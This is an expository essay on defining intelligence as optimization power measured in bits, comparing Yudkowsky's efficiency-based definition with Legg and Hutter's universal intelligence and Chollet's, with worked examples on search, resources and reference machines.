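# Intelligence as Optimization Power, and What More Speed and Memory Would Add

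## What it means to call intelligence a power to steer outcomes

One influential account in artificial intelligence (AI) research treats intelligence as the capacity to steer the world toward outcomes an agent prefers. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American AI theorist most closely associated with the account, calls this capacity optimization power and argues that one can in principle measure it in bits, the unit of information. The definition doesn't involve consciousness or human-like thought, so it applies equally to machines and people. It also matters in practice, because computers keep gaining speed and memory, and predicting what that will do for AI systems requires some idea of what their ability consists of and how it depends on speed and memory.

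### A drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) introduced the idea with a car journey. A visitor to an unfamiliar city accepts a lift to the airport from a local friend. At each intersection the visitor has no idea which way the friend will go, but can predict before getting into the car that they will end up at the airport. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town, even though the turns would all be different.

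Most forecasts are worked out step by step. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be next year starts from the present positions of the planets and calculates forward. The visitor instead skips the steps and relies on three beliefs about the friend: that he wants the visitor to make the flight, that he plans well enough to get there, and that he knows the city. Yudkowsky draws the same lesson from chess. A weak player trying to predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, can only guess at the best move, and would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Someone who believes Kasparov is the stronger of the two is making a forecast about the result, by giving a higher probability to the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov has won.

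An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as anyone cares about, such as being at the airport in good time, at the airport too late, or lost in the suburbs. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better each one is. We need this ranking to judge how well anybody steers, because a driver who ends up at the departures hall has driven badly if he meant to reach the beach. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contrasts steering with prediction. Two minds that become very good at predicting the same events will tend to agree, because they check their predictions against the same reality, but they may still pursue quite different outcomes even if they are equally good at steering.

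A ranking of outcomes is not enough when the driver has to gamble. Suppose the highway gets the visitor there early nine days in ten but jams on the tenth, so that the visitor misses the flight, while the back roads always get there just in time. The driver can't choose a road just by knowing that early is better than just in time and that both are better than a missed flight. He needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that reflects how much better it is than the others. With 100 for early, 95 for just in time and 0 for a missed flight, the highway is worth 90 on average and the back roads 95, so he takes the back roads. If the visitor hates running for the gate and just in time is worth only 80, he takes the highway, even though the ranking is the same.

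The standard justification for utility functions is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either acts inefficiently or can be described as having probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Utilities have no natural unit, however, since adding 3 to all of them or multiplying them all by 5 changes none of the agent's choices. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that we therefore can't rank two agents with different goals by comparing the average utility each achieves.

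We can compare how unlikely their successes were. This requires a baseline probability for each outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes this baseline as a default distribution, which is what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. For the drive to the airport, a natural choice is a car that turns at random at every intersection. The visitor's own expectations won't work as a baseline, because the visitor already expects to arrive. The baseline has to leave out the friend's planning but keep the streets, the traffic and the car as they are, and people may disagree about how to do that. For example, one could instead assume that the car stays parked outside the house, which makes the same arrival look far more impressive.

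A bit is one halving of probability. If a car turning at random would reach the airport in time on one trip in eight, the friend's success counts as 3 bits, and if it would do so on one trip in 1,024, the success counts as 10. Optimization power thus measures how small a target the agent hits among all possible outcomes, where the target includes every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of 20 bits, which corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

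### Pinballs and thermostats

Readers of the airport post soon objected that its argument would also apply to things that aren't intelligent. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* wrote that a pinball bounces off the bumpers in ways nobody can calculate and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that someone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom without considering where it is heading, whereas someone who knows the odds of each of Kasparov's moves still can't predict the winner without knowing that he is trying to win. This reply holds only when the odds are rough, like those an ordinary player could supply, because exact odds for every move in every position would be enough to predict the winner.

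Yudkowsky accepts something close to this. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, he writes that a description in terms of goals is useful when an observer can predict a narrow final result but not the detailed steps leading to it. A coin that always lands heads needs no such description, because "it always lands heads" fully describes its behavior. A sufficiently powerful observer might not need to consider a human being's goals either, since it could follow the workings of the brain as one follows the parts of a machine. Whether something counts as an optimizer therefore depends in part on the observer.

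A further commenter brought up the thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room indefinitely, without being able to say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. To a control engineer there is nothing mysterious here: the device chooses its actions to produce the result, so the actions vary and the result does not. This objection is aimed at the air of wonder in Yudkowsky's post more than at the concept, which has room for humble cases. He himself prefers the wider term "optimization process" and applies it to natural selection, which has no mind at all. James Albus, an American robotics engineer, had asked for just such breadth in 1991, in a passage that MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* quotes with approval: a useful definition should cover everything from an insect to an Einstein, and from a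 thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization in California that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

### Where the idea came from

Psychologists linked the mind to goals long before there were computers. According to *Introduction to William James*, James held in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them is the mark of a mind's presence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes similar phrases among its definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, considered judgment the fundamental faculty, and also called it practical sense and the ability to adapt to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, described intelligence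 as a global ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.

Engineers and computer scientists described the idea in more mechanical terms. Ashby (1956), a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued that intelligence is fundamentally selection, as when a chess player selects one of the legal moves. The Principia Cybernetica Web's online dictionary entry *Intelligence* gives his definition as "appropriate selection" and relates it to the amount of information someone applies to a situation, which is already close to counting in bits. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote of behavior that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity". In 1991, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to rapidly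 find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. Yudkowsky regards Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition, Legg and Hutter's own, and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the closest in the collection to his.

Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They summarize intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments, an idea they had already expressed as a formula in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

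Several definitions in the survey don't include a goal, so MIRI reads it generously when it cites it as a finding that definitions of intelligence converge on this idea. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and Lewis Terman defined it as abstract thinking. The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines it as the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge, and the AI researcher Roger Schank defines it as "getting better over time". Legg and Hutter say learning and understanding are implicit in their own definition because both help an agent to succeed, but one could as easily start from learning and treat success as its consequence. Legg and Hutter also grant that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct.

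In a series of blog posts that began with *Optimization* on September 13, 2008, Yudkowsky added a measure to the goal-based view of intelligence. He also separated achieving goals by thinking well from achieving them by having a lot of resources, which are not distinguished in ordinary speech. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, draws this distinction by using "optimization power" for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, including with the help of allies and resources, and "intelligence" for the part of that ability that comes from mental faculties. The friend with a car has more optimization power than the same friend on foot, but is no more intelligent. Yudkowsky goes further and treats efficiency, meaning results per unit of resources used, as part of intelligence.

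### What might add to it

If steering power depends partly on resources, a machine might gain it in ways that are closed to people. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher then affiliated with MIRI, surveyed the possibilities for what he called digital minds, minds that run on a computer. Some of these would be uploads, software copies of human brains, and others would be artificial general intelligences that programmers had built from scratch. He sorted their possible advantages over humans into four groups:

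- Hardware: greater serial speed, for steps that a computer must do one after another because each needs the result of the last; greater parallel power, for steps that it can do at the same time on separate processors; and more memory.
- Self-improvement: better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and changes to the mind's own motivation, for instance to remove boredom.
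- Cooperation: the ability to make copies, perfect cooperation among them, better communication, and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps that a digital mind might lack: limited computation and faulty rules of thumb, biases toward a human point of view, and reasoning that serves social ends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a list of ten in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Five concern hardware:

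- the speed of the computing elements, where he compares neurons with microprocessors;
- the speed of communication inside the system, which limits how large a brain can grow and still work as one unit;
- the number of computing elements, which in an animal has to fit inside a skull;
- storage capacity, for both working memory and long-term memory;
- reliability, lifespan, additional sensors and similar benefits.

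The remaining five concern software:

- editability, since experiments on a program are easier than experiments on a brain;
- duplicability, or the making of exact copies to fill whatever hardware is available;
- goal coordination, among copies that share a single aim;
- memory sharing, by which every copy could learn what any one of them had learned in the past hour;
- new modules, senses and algorithms, such as a faculty for programming that works as effortlessly as human vision.

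Both lists predate the AI systems now in general use. Most of these systems are built around language models, which have their own vocabulary. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write software or carry on a conversation. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, of which there are often billions. Training sets their values, which together hold what the model has learned. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. The context window is the amount of text or other input the model can take into account at one time. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

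The older categories still apply, with some adjustment. Parameters and the context window are both kinds of memory, with parameters closer to what a person has learned over the years and the context window closer to the papers on their desk. A model can use inference compute serially, on one long line of reasoning, or in parallel, on many separate attempts at the same problem.

### Two open questions

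Someone who accepts that people and machines steer outcomes may still reject this account of intelligence. They may hold that intelligence is something else, such as how quickly a system learns a new skill, or that most of the power to steer lies outside any individual mind, in accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. Another objection is that this power may be impossible to measure outside a game or a toy problem, because the measurement depends on a baseline and on the agent's preferences.

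Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He answered with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that lines of code should be counted as lines spent, not lines produced. Memory and processing power are likewise spent, and what matters is what a system achieves with them. The economist Robin Hanson suggested using a production function, as economists do for factories, to ask how much output rises when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Yudkowsky admitted in reply that his own method of dividing by total resources was little more than a reminder to pay attention to them, but he saw a difficulty with Hanson's. If a mind trades processor time against memory at a certain rate, an observer cannot tell from the rate alone whether it reflects the true relative value of the two or only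 how badly that mind uses one of them.

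## The view that intelligence is efficient steering across many domains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives his full definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is the steering of outcomes, "cross-domain" means that the steering works in many fields, and "efficient" means that it doesn't use much computation. He adds the last two conditions to exclude things that steer powerfully but that few people would call intelligent. He gives a formula only for the power to steer.

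### The calculation in bits

The formula needs the agent's preference ordering and a baseline. Take the outcome the agent achieved, add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes the agent ranks at least as high (including that one), and call the total P. Then:

optimization power = −log₂ P bits

Suppose a machine has eight possible states, each with a baseline probability of 1/8, and its owner ranks them from best to worst without ties. Let P be the baseline probability of getting a state at least as good as the one achieved. For the best state, P is 1/8, so achieving it takes 3 bits of optimization. For the second best, the case that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* works through, P is 2/8, which gives 2 bits. For the fourth best, P is 4/8, which gives 1 bit. The worst state takes 0 bits, because every state is at least as good. The result depends on the baseline as well as the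 ranking. If the machine drifts into its best state half the time when left alone, achieving that state takes only 1 bit. Critics doubt that anyone can settle the baseline and the ranking outside such small examples.

An action with uncertain results scores the average of the bits for its possible outcomes. A button that puts the machine in its best or worst state with equal probability scores 1.5 bits, less than a button that always produces the second-best state. The owner may still prefer the gamble if the second-best state is hardly better than the worst. For such cases, Yudkowsky suggests in *Measuring Optimization Power* using a utility function and asking what share of all possible plans would yield at least as much average utility as the one the agent chose.

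Logarithms are useful here because the fraction of possibilities that meet a goal can be extremely small. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle. The Corolla isn't optimal, since a few other arrangements would be faster or safer, but someone trying arrangements at random would need many times the age of the universe to find even a wagon.

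Logarithms also make it possible to add scores from separate tasks. Suppose an agent does two unrelated tasks, and gets a result with a baseline chance of 1 in 4 on one and 1 in 8 on the other. The chance of doing that well on both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits, the sum of the 2 bits and 3 bits for the separate tasks. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) points out that when Claude Shannon founded information theory, he required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. The post suggests that an equivalent rule for optimization would be natural, but hardly begins to formulate it.

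One difficulty is that an agent with two tasks also cares how they trade off. Take two of the eight-state machines, and suppose the owner gets the second-best state on each, for 2 bits apiece. Of the 64 combinations, 4 are at least as good on both machines, so the total is 4 bits, as expected. But if the owner judges a pair of states by adding their ranks, a best state with a third-best state is as good as two second-bests. Six combinations are then at least as good as the owner's, and the total falls to 3.4 bits. The bits are therefore sure to add up only if the tasks are independent and we judge each separately.

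### What the count is for

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky uses flight to explain what he wanted from a definition of intelligence. A "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon wouldn't have helped the Wright brothers much, and he thinks IQ tests are tied to humans in the same way. He has a similar complaint about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Knowing that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly doesn't help anyone build an airplane. The brothers needed a quantity like lift, which applies to both birds and aircraft. For intelligence, Yudkowsky proposes the rarity of a result as such a quantity, because it doesn't depend on what a mind is made of or what it is trying to achieve.

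The count can also serve as evidence of an optimizer. A result worth many bits suggests that something was steering, because such a good result would be very surprising otherwise. Yudkowsky imagines that we find alien cables in space that turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. An engineer could see that they are an extraordinarily good way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. But the observer also needs some idea of how strong the supposed optimizer is. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, if any optimizer that might be around would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

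Yudkowsky tests a claim about a mind's goal by asking whether knowing the goal and the mind's power lets us give a shorter description of what happens. Without this test, someone could toss a coin 30 times, claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and credit the mind with 30 bits. That claim fails because stating the goal takes as long as listing the tosses. "It tries to win at chess" passes because it is short and helps predict the results of thousands of games.

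Bits don't measure how hard a task is, though. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed two tasks that each require ten million binary digits as output. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, although any programmer would find the song much harder. Yudkowsky replied that identical digits look easy only because a person immediately sees the short program that produces them, and that a searcher trying sequences blindly would find them harder than the song. In his view, people judge how impressive a solution is by the effort of finding a method, and overlook the work of carrying it out. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, still had to search for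 good moves in every game after its programmers had worked out how it should play.

His reply is fair, but it means that a program a few lines long can score almost ten million bits by printing only ones. We also need to know what else the program can do and what resources it uses.

### Why the definition requires breadth

Yudkowsky explains what he means by "cross-domain" by comparing animals with a human engineer. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue was like the bee, because it could steer a chessboard into positions where it had won, even against the world champion, but could do nothing else.

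Narrowness is a particular weakness in a conflict. An asteroid heading for Earth could do enormous damage, but it won't correct its course if we deflect it. A tiger is more of a problem, because it follows prey that runs or dodges and waits under the tree if the prey climbs. But Yudkowsky notes that someone who comes back with a tank or poisoned meat will beat the tiger, because these belong to a domain it never evolved to deal with.

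Yudkowsky makes the same point about Kasparov, who had to compete at chess with Deep Blue, a machine that examined hundreds of millions of moves per second. If the rules had allowed Kasparov to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. A kick takes very little optimization compared with a game of grandmaster chess, but Deep Blue had no model of kicks and no way to prevent one. Kasparov's advantage was partly physical, since he had legs and Deep Blue relied on a person even to move its pieces. Even a perfect understanding of kicks would not have let it stop one. Still, the example shows that we can't predict who will win from bits counted within one domain when an opponent can act outside it. This is why Yudkowsky refuses to measure intelligence by skill at a game. The rules of chess forbid shortcuts like taking the opponent's queen off the board, but such shortcuts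 would count as creative in most of life.

The breadth of an intelligence is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky accepts that no mind could steer well in every conceivable universe, since nearly all would be featureless disorder. He describes the domain where humans steer well as something like fairly simple processes in orderly universes, which is still far broader than a beaver's domain.

### Why it requires efficiency

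Natural selection also works across domains. It produced the bee, the beaver and the tiger, and it can exploit any chain of cause and effect that influences how many descendants an organism leaves. If only breadth and power mattered, evolution would count as more intelligent than any engineer, since no engineer can build a butterfly. But evolution is inefficient, because it works by trying out changes on living things over millions of generations. Yudkowsky cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution couldn't do in a billion years. He thinks this is because the student can reason about whole classes of solutions at once, but he notes that this is a hypothesis about human minds and not part of the definition.

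In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he goes further, claiming that human engineers would far surpass biology if they too had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Nobody can test this. It is much easier to accept his more modest claim that engineers need far less time and material than evolution does.

A commenter on *Optimization* gave a more technical reason to take resources into account. If we ignore the number of attempts, the time and other resources used, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. It always gets the top score and requires no insight. This method is sensible for a machine with eight states, but nobody could use it to design a Corolla.

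Yudkowsky therefore applies Dijkstra's remark about lines of code to processing power and memory, and counts them as resources used. MIRI illustrates this with two agents that are equally good at shaping the world to their preferences, although one needs far more resources. They have the same optimization power, but the agent that needs less seems to be optimizing more intelligently. Shane Legg objected to making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence.

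### How power and intelligence come apart

More speed and memory allow an AI system to hit smaller targets, which raises its optimization power. But this view measures intelligence by how efficiently a system uses its resources, and the extra hardware counts as a resource, so the system's intelligence may fall.

A program could design radio antennas by generating designs at random and keeping the best one. The best of N random designs will typically rank in about the top 1/N of all designs, which amounts to roughly log₂ N bits of optimization power. Doubling the number of tries therefore adds about one bit. The table compares this program, on three sizes of computer, with another that uses some knowledge of antennas to try only promising designs.

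| Program | Designs tried | Optimization power | Bits per 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,024 | about 10 bits | 9.8 |
| Random search, twice the computation | 2,048 | about 11 bits | 5.4 |
| Random search, 1,024 times the computation | 1,048,576 | about 20 bits | 0.02 |
| Informed search | 1,024 | 20 bits | 19.5 |

Doubling the computation makes the random search about a tenth more powerful but, if we divide its power by the number of tries, only a little over half as intelligent as before. With enough computation, it finds antennas as good as those of the informed search. A customer who only wants a good antenna, and doesn't pay for the computer, has no reason to prefer one program to the other. Yudkowsky would accept this, since he recommends talking about optimization power directly when the question is how much impact something has. In *Optimization* he argues that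 this power determines whether an AI system could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, whether or not we call the system intelligent.

Dividing by resources is crude, as Yudkowsky admitted to Hanson. He gave the example of a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected that the 80-bit mind was much better designed. He was probably right. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the 40-bit mind may just be guessing at random, at one operation per guess. Random guessing would need about 10²⁴ operations to achieve 80 bits, about 600 billion times as many as the 80-bit mind used.

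It might be better to subtract the bits that a blind search could achieve with the same resources. The 40-bit mind would then score zero and the 80-bit mind about 39 bits. In the table, all three random searches would score zero, however large the computer, and the informed search would score 10. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering instead of a number. A partial ordering ranks one mind above another when it does better with the same resources, but leaves some pairs of minds unranked.

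The answer also depends on which resource we count. A processor twice as fast can do the same search in half the time, so the system becomes twice as intelligent per second but no more intelligent per operation. Extra memory can save operations, for instance by storing results the program would otherwise recalculate. The system then does better per operation and possibly worse per byte. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested also asking how well a mind can use additional resources. A human mind with ten times the memory might work hardly any better, or might be overwhelmed.

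Yudkowsky warned that his own definition might not suit the question of what happens as AI systems gain resources. He had devised it for other purposes, and the size of the target an agent hits doesn't correspond very directly to most of what we can observe in history. He preferred to ask about returns on investment, meaning how much cognitive work we get from more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and how much further improvement that work can produce. He didn't think this required an exact definition of intelligence, just as early scientists could ask why fire is hot without knowing what fire is.

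### Later versions of the view

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the definition in a 2012 survey of the debate about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. They hoped the definition would avoid the usual objections to human-centered ideas of intelligence. Muehlhauser presented it again in 2013, in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, as a useful but still imprecise working definition. He liked that it refers to performance, which we can observe from outside, and not to whatever produces it.

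Muehlhauser didn't think an imprecise definition of intelligence would hold up research. He pointed out that engineers had made progress on self-driving cars without a definition precise enough to settle whether a car guided by a buried cable should count. He suggested that researchers could make the definition of intelligence more exact by choosing a standard set of preferences and environments, giving more weight to those that matter most (for example, more to doing science than to painting abstract art), and deducting something for the resources an agent uses.

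Yudkowsky and Soares put the view more simply in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, they describe intelligence as two types of work, predicting the world and steering it. Matthan's examples are expecting the sun to rise in the east and following directions to a place. The book's online supplement compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common on the inside, but all convert other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent, at least within its domain. The stock market does this work by predicting short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish does it by steering chess games.

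The supplement also explains how to score predictions. Suppose we reward an AI system with the probability it assigned to what happened. If it believes that the sky has an 80% chance of being blue, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A forecast of 100% scores 0.8 on average, so this reward encourages overconfidence. If we reward the logarithm of the probability instead, an honest forecast gets the best average score, because a wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty. Logarithmic scores also add up like bits of optimization. A system that gives 80% to a blue sky and, independently, 50% to dry ground gets the same total as one that gives 40% to the two together. Unlike optimization power, this score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

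Actual minds can't separate prediction from steering. A physicist who wants to predict better may have to design an experiment, discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and find some, all of which is steering.

The 2025 version doesn't divide by resources. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement, applies the word "intelligence" to capabilities and not to the processes behind them. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, nevertheless accuses the book of hiding its conclusion in the definition. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the supplement, says that an AI system could have advantages such as thinking much faster than people, never needing sleep and making copies of itself, even before anyone improves the quality of its thinking. The 2008 definition would have counted the computation needed to run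 those copies among the resources to divide by.

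## Two other definitions: success across environments and efficiency in learning

Two other definitions from AI research treat resources differently from Yudkowsky's. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, measure how well an agent does across a huge range of environments and deduct nothing for the hardware it needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests for AI systems, deducts for prior knowledge and practice but not for hardware. Whether a system becomes more intelligent when its owner buys a bigger computer can therefore depend on which of the three definitions is used.

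### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs, whatever hardware they run on. In their model, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two 50-cent coins and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and guess differently.

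In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent learns the goal from rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. A brilliant agent with no interest in the rewards would therefore do badly on it. Yudkowsky instead ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences.

The formula adds up the agent's success in every environment and gives simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

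- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
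- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

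Limiting the total reward removes the need for a separate rule on how much early and late rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the explorer has averaged only 0.36, but after 1,000 turns it has averaged 0.936 and is ahead. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter leave this to each environment, which can give at most 1 unit of reward in total, early or late.

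The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. This reasoning can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who offers a player twenty $10 notes one by one and hands over each note if the player says yes, but shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no and survive. The measure therefore rewards reasoning that works well on average across all environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for adopting it.

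Suppose there were only two environments, a maze with a complexity of 1 bit and a card game with a complexity of 3 bits. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) The maze then has a weight of 1/2 and the card game 1/8. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0. A's score is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475, and B's is 0.6 × 1/2 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.425. A counts as more intelligent, even though B earns more in total before weighting.

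This sum rewards breadth, so it needs no separate "cross-domain" condition. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a complicated environment with little weight and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would beat it, because a great many environments have some simple pattern to exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, with the same weights as the formula, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, because no program can work out K in general. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments.

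### The choice of reference machine

A reference machine works like a programming language. One language might have a built-in command for mazes, so that a maze takes few bits to describe, while another has one for card games. If changing the language swaps the two weights in the example, A scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2125 and B scores 0.6 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/2 = 0.575, which makes B the more intelligent agent even though neither agent has changed.

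The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, but it matters here because each bit of change in complexity doubles or halves a weight. One machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. Even a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024, and a shift of 2 bits was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

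Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the choice of reference machine. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that without such a restriction, for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as anyone likes.

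They choose a machine that gives a very high weight to one special environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent does what a favored program would do, but gives no further reward after the first departure. AIXI with this machine will copy the favored program unless its prospects are already very poor, because it expects any other action to end its rewards. It therefore never learns that it could safely act differently. If the favored program is a bad one, AIXI's score on an ordinary machine can be close to the minimum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

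We can just as easily rig the test against an AIXI that uses an ordinary machine. We find its first action and give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that takes a different first action can score at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

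Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and that nobody would choose them, but they don't know of a satisfactory test for a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by giving machines probabilities that depended on how easily they could simulate one another. He looked for a set of probabilities that would stay the same when he repeated the process, but none exists. We could instead require short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but then somebody has to choose the ordinary machine, and the requirement might not exclude much. A rigged machine that makes AIXI copy another program as long as it expects a reward of at least about one in a thousand needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

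These proofs show that choosing a suitable machine can make almost any agent rank first, but they don't show that the rankings of agents people care about would differ between machines people would really use. Researchers could check this by generating random environments in several common programming languages, running the same agents in all of them and comparing the rankings. If the rankings agreed, the problem would be mostly theoretical. Yudkowsky's measure has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the baseline.

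### Why Legg and Hutter don't charge for memory

The formula contains no term for time, energy or hardware. It treats the agent as a rule that maps past events to the next action, however much computation the rule requires. A system can therefore become more intelligent just by getting more memory. In one environment that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent receives a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The crude table-keeping program can't exploit this because it ignores its previous action. A version that records the last two turns can exploit it, along with any pattern the simpler version can exploit, so it generally scores higher. Recording more turns raises the score further.

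More computation can help in the same way. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for nothing and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting for two turns. An agent that works out its next two rewards will therefore climb, but one that considers only its next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

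Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case in which an agent stores what AIXI would do in every possible situation during its first thousand turns, or however many it takes until the remaining rewards hardly matter. The table would be far too large to build, but an agent that only looked up answers in it would score almost as high as AIXI.

Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits to the definition and judged the idea "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so. But if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argued that its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the person. They still described getting the most intelligence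 out of each unit of computation as a key goal of AI research.

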